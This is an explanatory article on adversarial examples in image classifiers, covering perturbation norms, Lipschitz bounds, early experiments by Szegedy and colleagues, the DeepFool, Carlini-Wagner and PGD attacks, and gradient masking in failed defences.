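# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: why tiny changes to an image can move it far in a network's view

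## What is an adversarial example, and how is closeness between images measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while people still see the original class. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) give the example of a panda picture that a neural network labels correctly. After someone adds faint noise, the network labels it a wombat, though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers had already fooled the simpler classifiers in spam filters by 2004, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

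These cases are puzzling because the same networks classify ordinary photographs with high accuracy, including photographs they were not trained on. To explain them, we must say what a network computes and what it means to change an image "slightly".

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey-scale image and three, for red, green and blue, for a colour image. Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (full intensity). An image with n values is then a point, x, in a space of n dimensions, and all possible images of that format fill a cube whose sides have length 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) follow this convention in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

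Three collections of labelled images appear often in the research. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with 60,000 images for training. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet has much larger photographs and, in its standard form, 1,000 classes. At the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, each photograph has 150,528 values.

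A neural network is a chain of fairly simple functions called layers, in which the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A popular choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers that the network computes for an image at an inner layer is the image's representation, or embedding, which Szegedy and colleagues write as φ(x). We can therefore measure the distance between two images using either their pixels or their representations, and images that are close by one measure need not be close by the other.

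The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's label is the class with the largest value. People usually treat these outputs as probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that a network is right two times in three when its top output is 0.67.

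Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example just given, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be varied, showing how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights against the gradient to lower the loss. Someone looking for an adversarial example can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign of each slope then shows whether increasing or decreasing that pixel value raises the loss.

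The network assigns a label to every point of the cube, dividing it into decision regions, one for each label. A region may have a complicated shape and may consist of several separate pieces. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and the two highest logits are equal there.

### The formal definition

Let C(x) be the label that a network gives to image x, and C\*(x) the correct label. An altered image is x′ = x + δ, where the perturbation δ lists the change to each pixel value. Carlini and Wagner distinguish two goals. In an untargeted attack, x′ has to be close to x and C(x′) has to differ from C\*(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and needs C(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder, but a method for them also yields untargeted examples. With ten classes, the attacker can run it for each of the nine wrong labels and keep the closest result.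 The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the label, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target, the hardest one and one drawn at random.

The "correct label" of an altered image is less obvious, because nobody photographed it. Petersen and Zech therefore introduce a ground-truth classifier g, which stands for the label a person would give to any point in the space, with an extra label, 0, for images that show nothing relevant. For a network h and a size limit, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example to the original x if the distance between them is below the limit, g gives both the same non-zero label, and h gives x the same label as g but gives x′ a different one. The requirement on g excludes changes that really turn a panda into a wombat, and requiring h to be right about x excludes photographs the network already misclassified.

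A panda photograph with computed noise added does not come from the distribution of ordinary panda photographs. Petersen and Zech point out that a classifier can perform as well as possible on all data from its ordinary distribution and still have adversarial examples, which lie just outside those data. High accuracy on a test set therefore does not rule them out.

### Two measures of size

The definition needs a distance, and researchers mostly take it from a family of formulas known as Lp norms. Two matter most here. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation:

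‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

A limit on the L∞ norm allows every value in the image to change, but none by more than the limit. A limit on the L2 norm restricts the combined size of the changes, which can be spread thinly over the whole image or concentrated in a few pixels. The literature also uses an L0 count, which is the number of pixels altered, regardless of how much each one changes. A perturbation's L2 norm is at least as large as its L∞ norm and at most √n times as large, where n is the number of values in the image.

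The factor of √n makes the L2 length grow with the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each of them changes by 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, the L∞ size is 0.031 and the L2 length is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. For comparison, two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart, because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the squared distance between the points averages 3,072/6 = 512. The perturbation is roughly a thirteenth as long. Random points in the cube look like coloured static, so 22.6 indicates the size of the space, not a typical distance between two photographs.

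The figure of 8/255 is a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to adversarial examples, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. On CIFAR-10 it allows perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ or up to 0.5 in L2; on ImageNet the L∞ limit is 4/255. An L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by only about 2.3/255, but the same length could also move a single value by half its range, which would exceed the L∞ limit. On an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.1. That is three and a half times the length produced by changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, even though each value changes by half as much. Raw L2 lengths from different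 datasets are therefore not comparable. Szegedy and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the L2 length by √n, which gives the root-mean-square change per value.

### Why "imperceptible" is a claim about people

Papers often describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible. Whether a person can see a change depends on their eyesight, the screen and the viewing distance, and testing it requires asking people to look. A norm doesn't measure this, because it is calculated only from pixel values. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms they use perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, and they adopt them largely because earlier work did.

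The L2 and L∞ norms match only loosely how different two images look. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, so the change has an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73. Brightening all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives almost exactly the same length. A white dot on a dark background is plain to see, but a viewer could easily miss an even brightening of 3%. The L∞ norm separates these two changes, but it gives the same size to an even brightening and to a chequerboard that raises half the values by 8/255 and lowers the other half by the same amount, which would look like grain. Both norms can also be large for images that look much the same, such as a photograph and a copy shifted sideways by one pixel, because the shift greatly changes the values along every sharp edge.

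Croce and colleagues take their perturbation limits from the literature, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same. This is a weaker requirement than invisibility, since a viewer may well notice grain in a picture at 8/255 and still see a cat. Croce and colleagues also call resistance to small Lp perturbations necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and list attempts to match human perception more closely, including limits on spatial distortions and colour shifts. Lp norms remain in use because they are simple to compute and optimise, but they measure pixel changes exactly and only approximate how different two images look to people.

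### The nearest misclassified image and the fixed budget

With a norm in hand, one can ask how far an image lies from trouble. The minimal perturbation is the smallest change, in a stated norm, that alters the network's label. Szegedy and colleagues write the targeted version as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a label l, find the r that

minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

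where f is the classifier and the last condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range. The untargeted minimum is the smallest such r over all labels other than the current one. Geometrically it is the distance from x to the nearest point in another decision region, in other words to the decision boundary. Nobody can usually compute it exactly for a large network, and Szegedy and colleagues settle for an approximation. Any misclassified image that a search turns up gives an upper bound: the true minimum is at most that far away, and it may be closer.

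The alternative is to fix a perturbation budget, ε, and search within it for the most damaging change, usually the one that raises the loss most. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into these two families. A minimum-norm search gives the length of the perturbation it finds for each image, and its result tends to lie just across the boundary, where the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the correct one. A fixed-budget search shows whether an attack succeeded at ε. Because it doesn't minimize the size of the change, it may end deep inside the wrong region, where the network gives the wrong label a high probability.

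If we knew each image's exact minimal perturbation, we could answer the fixed-budget question for every ε. Suppose that five test images have minimal L2 perturbations of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, where 0 means the network already misclassifies the image. Ordinary accuracy is then 80%. At a budget of 0.5, only the last two images are safe, so the share of safe images is 40%. At a budget of 1, it is 20%. Researchers call this share the robust accuracy. Another common summary is the median minimal perturbation, which is 0.3 here.

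Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that checking this is intractable in general, so researchers instead publish the share that the network still labels correctly under the strongest attack they tried. That share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Training on adversarial examples can raise robust accuracy, but the published figure is still only an upper bound for networks trained this way.

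### How far a function can stretch a distance

A complementary approach starts from the network and asks how quickly its output can change at all. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance, and its value depends on the norms on the two sides.

A small constant L can guarantee that an image has no adversarial examples nearby. Petersen and Zech consider a classifier with two classes that computes one score and uses its sign as the label. If the score for an image has the correct sign and a size of at least s, then no adversarial example exists at any distance below s/L. For example, if the score is 2 and L is 10, a change of length less than 0.2 moves the score by less than 2, so the sign stays the same. When L is large, even a score far from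 zero guarantees little protection.

Szegedy and colleagues bound L for a network with many layers by multiplying the layers' constants. The product grows quickly. Eight layers that each stretch distances by at most 5 give a bound of 5⁸, or 390,625. This bound is probably too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum, and Szegedy and colleagues caution that a large bound does not by itself imply that adversarial examples exist. Petersen and Zech therefore also give a version with a local constant, which covers only inputs near one image and may be far smaller.

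The same inequality applies to inner representations. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of 10 in the L2 norm, adding 8/255 to every value of the CIFAR-10 image can move its representation by at most 17.4. The constant sets only an upper limit, so the representations of two quite different photographs may be closer together than 17.4.

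## What did the first experiments find?

The earliest work on fooling classifiers dealt mainly with email. A typical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, added up the weights in a message, and blocked it if the sum passed a threshold. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated the contest between filter and spammer as a game in which every change to a message has a cost. For a given spam message, they computed the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost set of changes that gets it past the filter. This is a minimal perturbation whose size is measured by cost instead of by a norm.

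Adding random words to spam was a poor way to get it past a filter. Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a test he presented in 2004, in which he padded spam with random words and the filter let through only 0.04% of it. When he could see which messages arrived, he used them to train a second filter, and after 10,000 messages to one recipient he had a short list of words that got spam through. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek found that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. But adding fewer than 150 words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam got half of the blocked messages past either of two filters. If the spammer could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough.

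Both filters were linear, since they only added up weights, and some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files. Its designers reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple to test a non-linear one.

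In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade classifiers. Their method repeatedly changes a malicious file in the direction that most lowers the classifier's "malicious" score, while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. They first demonstrated the method on MNIST, altering a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, an average of about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel, and the result only weakly resembled a 7. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF file was almost always enough to get it past a linear classifier.

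Neural networks seemed much more robust in the PDF test, partly because the search failed. The networks' scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave no useful direction. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, the altered files evaded the networks far more often.

### From interpreting networks to fooling them

Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar search while trying to interpret what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected that changing the label a network gives an image would require visible changes to the object or its background.

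Researchers commonly interpreted an inner unit by finding the images that activated it most and looking for what those images shared. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and for random weighted combinations of units in the same layer. They used an MNIST network and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012 with eight layers of weights. The images found for random combinations looked just as coherent as those found for single units, sharing, for example, a stroke in the same place. They concluded that the meaningful information lies in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual units. They based this on judging rows of example images by eye.

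Their second question concerned the network as a whole. Many computer vision methods assume that a classifier that labels an image correctly will also correctly label all images very close to it. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues tried to find the shortest perturbation r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l, the problem stated earlier.

A gradient method cannot directly handle the condition that the label must be l, because the label changes abruptly at the decision boundary. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

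minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first term grows with the size of the perturbation r. The second is the loss the network would have if l were the correct label, so it falls as the network gives l a higher probability. The constant c balances the two. When c is large, the best r is very short and the label stays the same. Lowering c makes r longer, until the label changes to l. One can therefore try different values of c to find the shortest perturbation that changes the label. In the formula as printed, the largest c that works gives this perturbation, although Szegedy and colleagues describe the search as finding the smallest.

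For each c they ran a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values in range. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. The procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. A network's loss generally isn't convex, so the perturbations they found may be larger than the smallest ones that would work, and stronger search methods came later.

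### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues found a small change to each image in the MNIST training set that made a network misclassify it. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average distortion was 0.058, or about 15 grey levels out of 255. This is equivalent to an L2 length of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. For a similar network with 200 units per layer, it was 0.065.

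The simplest model tested was a linear softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers and computes each logit as a weighted sum of pixels. Fooling it took a distortion of 0.062, almost the same as for the deep networks, although its test error was 7.4% and theirs was about 1.6%. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, raised the required distortion to 0.10 and then to 0.14, but it also raised the linear classifier's test error to 9.4% and then to 20%.

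Random noise had much less effect. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 1.7 times the average perturbation for the 100-unit network. Neither deep network misclassified any of the noisy images. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.3 raised their error rates to only 5% and 4.3%. Even at a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, accuracy was 51% in the example they show. The networks were therefore stable in most directions around an image and unstable in a few that a search could find.

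The changes on photographs were much smaller. Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of various subjects until AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than 2 levels out of 255 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the MNIST tests. They chose the examples they display at random, so these are not just the most striking ones. They also trained a car detector on the last layer of QuocNet, a network of about a billion parameters trained on unlabelled YouTube images, and made the detector miss cars it had recognised before.

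The researchers report finding a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They judged by eye how closely the altered images resembled the originals, and they describe no test with other viewers.

### Other networks made the same mistakes

To test whether minimal perturbations exploited accidents of a single network's training, Szegedy and colleagues gave the altered MNIST images to networks that had not been used to make them. Perturbations made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit one on 20.3% of images, and those made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit one on 6.6%.

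The perturbations made for linear classifiers also worked on deep networks if they were large enough. Those made for the classifier with the strongest weight decay had a size of 0.14 and caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% in the two deep networks. Random noise twice that size caused error rates of about 5%. The perturbations made for the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay had a size of 0.062 and caused error rates of only 2% and 3.9%.

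These networks had all learned from the same images, so their shared mistakes might have come from the training set. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had 123 units in the first and 456 in the second. This time they altered test images, on which each network originally had an error of about 2%. They repeated the test with the same perturbations amplified to 0.1.

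| Change to the test images | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
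| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for A produced an error of only 5.9% in C, compared with 2.4% for noise. When they were amplified from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of the same size gave 2.7%. (Szegedy and colleagues put the amplification at 40%, but it is about two-thirds.) A minimal perturbation only just crosses the boundary of the network it was made for, so a second network with a slightly different boundary may still label the image correctly. The amplified results suggest that the two networks are vulnerable to perturbations in similar directions, even though they shared no training images. Later studies test this on larger networks.

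Since the weaknesses were shared, Szegedy and colleagues hoped that training on adversarial examples would improve networks in general. They trained a 100-unit MNIST network on a mixture of ordinary images and a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples. Its error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw an improvement only when they perturbed the outputs of inner layers as well as the pixels. They don't report whether the network resisted new adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) later wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the method was impractical at the time because each round of training required a search that took a lot of computation.

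### How much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, the most the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs, to see where the instability might arise. Adding constants doesn't change distances, and the ReLU never increases them. A layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector, called the matrix's largest singular value. They used a Fourier transform to compute this factor for the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

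The bounds for the five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for the three fully connected layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplying them gives

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000.

The product leaves out the pooling layers, which cannot increase distances, and the normalisation layers, which have a separate bound. No single layer has an extreme value. The geometric mean of the eight factors is only about 5.5, but their product is about 800,000.

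Even a bound this large doesn't prove that AlexNet is unstable. Suppose a first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 1/10, and a second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound, which is their product, is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

A small product, by contrast, would rule out nearby adversarial examples. Suppose the correct logit leads the next by 10. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times the distance the whole list of logits moves. With a product of 2, no perturbation shorter than 10/(2√2), or about 3.5, could change the label. With a product of 790,000, the guaranteed distance is about 0.000009. The smallest change an ordinary image file can store, one level out of 255 in a single colour value, has a length of 0.004. This is more than 400 times the guaranteed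 distance, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change to such a file.

The evidence that AlexNet is unstable therefore comes from the ostrich images, since the bounds allow instability but do not prove it. Szegedy and colleagues add that the bounds do not explain why different networks share adversarial examples. They suggest penalising large layer bounds during training, but do not test this.

### Rare but everywhere?

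Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network could label new images so accurately if nearly every image has a misclassified neighbour. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A rational number is a fraction of two whole numbers. A point picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point. If adversarial examples were spread this way, a test set would almost never contain one, but a search could find one near any image.

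They offered this only as a possible explanation because they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. Their search found at least one misclassified point near each image, but it could not measure how much of the surrounding space is misclassified.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the analogy into an explicit classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It is always right on numbers drawn at random, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin then ask why training would produce such a strange rule. The only explanation Szegedy and colleagues had suggested was that deep networks are highly non-linear.

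The analogy with the rational numbers cannot be literally true of the networks they tested. The logits change continuously with the pixels, so if the correct logit is strictly the largest for some image, it is also the largest throughout a small ball around that image, and the ball contains no adversarial examples. Likewise, an adversarial example whose wrong label has strictly the largest logit has a small ball of misclassified points around it, whereas every rational number has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it. "Dense" can therefore only mean that some misclassified region lies within a short distance of nearly every image.

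The MNIST results also count against the idea that adversarial examples require small, scattered pockets. The linear softmax classifier needed about the same distortion as the deep networks, even though each of its decision regions is a single piece with flat sides. Goodfellow and colleagues later argued that nearly linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites experiments in which adversarial examples filled large, contiguous regions rather than scattered pockets.

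## How is the nearest misclassified image found, and how near is it?

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed the search that Szegedy and colleagues used and found that it took more than 50 seconds on a laptop to alter one CIFAR-10 image. Their own method, also called DeepFool, took about one second on the same network and found slightly smaller perturbations. It treats the network as if it were linear, solves that easier problem exactly, and repeats from the altered image.

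### DeepFool

Take a classifier with two classes that computes a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, and uses its sign as the label. The decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way to reach it is to move at right angles to it. The distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, and the minimal perturbation is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

The boundaries between a deep network's classes are curved, but the gradients of its logits at any point give a flat approximation to each one. DeepFool computes the image's distance to the approximate boundary with every other class, then moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries.

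Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values (0.5, 0.5), and the network labels it "cat". The "cat" logit leads "dog" by 0.6 and "truck" by 0.5. The "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit has the gradient (−3, 4), whose length is 5, so the approximate boundary with "dog" is 0.6/5 = 0.12 away. For "truck" the gradient is (2, 0), and the distance is 0.5/2 = 0.25. DeepFool therefore moves towards "dog", although "truck" has the higher score. The step is

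r = (0.6/25) × (−3, 4) = (−0.072, 0.096),

which has a length of 0.12 and takes the image to (0.428, 0.596). In a linear network, "cat" and "dog" would now be tied. In a real one, "cat" might still lead by 0.1, with a new gradient of (0, 4). A second step of (0, 0.025) then brings the total perturbation to (−0.072, 0.121), with a length of 0.141. Finally, DeepFool lengthens the total by 2% to push the image just over the boundary.

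The method also works for other norms. In the L∞ norm, the first step would lower one pixel and raise the other by the same amount, 0.6/(3 + 4) = 0.086.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. But each step goes to whichever boundary looks nearest at that moment, and they point out that the result may not be the smallest possible perturbation.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

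Carlini and Wagner returned to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, in which a single formula weighs the size of the perturbation against a loss, but they changed the loss. For a target label t, their L2 attack looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest other logit − logit of t, 0).

The second term is a logit margin. If "cat" has a logit of 5 and the target, "dog", has a logit of 2, the term equals 3. It falls to zero when the two logits are equal, and after that the search can reduce the total only by making the perturbation smaller. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in "dog", so minimizing it keeps moving the image further into the "dog" region.

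Here c multiplies the loss, so the best choice is usually the smallest c that still changes the label. To find it, the attack tries 20 values, narrowing the range each time, and runs up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, it writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjusts w instead of the pixel. It can also start from several random points near the original image, since a search from a single point may get stuck.

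Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. With random target labels, the average distortion was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the logit margin. With two losses that compared softmax probabilities instead of logits, the search succeeded on only 44% of images. The probability of a wrong class barely changes near the original image, so the search makes progress only if c, the weight on the loss, is very large. For one such loss, c averaged about a million. Nearer the boundary the probability changes quickly, and the same c makes the loss outweigh the distance term, so the search crosses the boundary without keeping the distance small.

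### Projected gradient descent

For a fixed perturbation budget, the standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It extends the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, to many smaller ones. In the L∞ norm each step is

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇ loss) ),

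where ∇ loss is the gradient with respect to the pixels at the current image, α is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. Suppose a colour value starts at level 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. If the gradient remains positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108. If the gradient changes sign, it comes down again. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an evaluator can restart it several times and keep the worst result for each image.

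To estimate a minimal perturbation with PGD, one has to repeat the search with different budgets and note the smallest that works.

### Why repeated searches find different perturbations

An image may have several misclassified neighbours at nearly the same distance. For example, an image might lie between two flat boundaries, 0.10 from the left one and 0.11 from the right one. The minimal perturbation then points left. If the image moves 0.01 to the right, the distances swap and the minimal perturbation points right, although its length is still 0.10. In general, moving an image by a distance d can change its true distance from the boundary by at most d, but the direction of the nearest boundary point can change abruptly. A slight change to the network's weights can have the same effect.

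The altered image that a search finds also depends on where the search starts. A network's loss has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss, and a gradient method climbs to one that is uphill from its starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For any one image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme values, but the altered images were far apart. They were about as far from each other as random points within the budget would be, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles. Halfway between two of these maxima, the loss was lower but still well above its value at a random point.

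So for these images, the amount of damage PGD could do was quite stable, but the pattern of pixel changes varied. A picture presented as a photograph's adversarial perturbation usually shows one of many. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no method relying on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD, but noted that isolated higher ones might exist.

Minimum-norm searches have the same weakness, and the perturbations they find can also differ in length. On the same CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool found perturbations with an average L2 length of 0.85, while Carlini and Wagner's attack found ones averaging 0.17 when it could choose the easiest wrong label. The figures differ only because the searches differ. Both are upper bounds on the true average distance, and the second is much tighter.

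### Measured distances

Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015, and a small CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy. They used 1,000 images from each dataset, and their attacks succeeded on all of them. The table gives average distances, with the L∞ distances also shown as levels out of 255.

| Distance and target label | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest wrong label | 0.17 | 0.32 |
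| L2, random wrong label | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L2, hardest or least likely label | 0.51 | 2.22 |
| L∞, easiest wrong label | 0.0092 (2.3 levels) | 0.004 (1.0 level) |
| L∞, random wrong label | 0.013 (3.3 levels) | 0.006 (1.5 levels) |
| L∞, hardest or least likely label | 0.019 (4.8 levels) | 0.01 (2.6 levels) |

The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a fifth of its images before any change was made, and these count as zero in the average distance of 0.17 to the easiest wrong label. Without them, the average would be about 0.21. The ImageNet figures cover only images that the network originally labelled correctly.

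Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.32, spread evenly over these values, changes each by only 0.16 of a level. Image files store whole levels, so a file at this distance could differ from the original in at most about one value in 40. Carlini and Wagner had to check that their perturbations survived rounding to whole levels. Rounding had rarely been a problem for earlier attacks, which made larger changes.

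We can estimate how much random noise it would take to change the network's answer by assuming that the boundary is flat. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s in every value also moves the image along any one direction with a standard deviation of s. To cross a boundary 0.32 away in about one attempt in six, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.32, or 82 levels, in every value, while the adversarial perturbation averages 0.16 of a level. For the CIFAR-10 network, the corresponding figures are 43 levels and 0.8 of a level. These estimates ignore curved boundaries, other classes and the limits on pixel values, but they agree with the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, in which noise much larger than the perturbations caused few errors.

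Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured size differently, dividing the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of the image. This ratio averaged 2.3% and 3.0% for two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.27% and 0.19% for the ImageNet networks CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet was more accurate than CaffeNet, and a smaller average change was enough to fool it.

A poor search can also mislead people about whether a network has improved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, then measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign measurements exaggerated the effect of the training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first round.

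### Gradient masking

All these searches need gradients that point towards misclassified images. If the gradients are zero, random or misleading, a search may fail even though such images lie close by. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The scale of the logits alone can make PGD fail. Suppose a network gives logits of 10, 8 and 5. Multiplying its last layer by 100 turns them into 1,000, 800 and 500 without changing any label or decision boundary. But the softmax probability of the second class falls from about 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

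Defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner tested, had this effect. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division afterwards. The average combined size of a network's logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The defence had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses logits instead of probabilities and succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 distance for the easiest wrong label from 0.17 to 0.36, but the misclassified images were still very close to the originals.

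Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for masking in nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on it, and they found three causes:

- Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run this step normally but, when computing the gradient, replace it with a smooth function that does nearly the same thing.
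- Others change the image or the network at random each time. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group repeats a computation so often that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer passes through the repeated steps.

With these changes, Athalye and colleagues fully broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the seventh. Without any adversarial training that their designers had combined with them, the six were between 0% and 9% accurate under attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples showed no sign of masking, and its accuracy under attack remained 47%.

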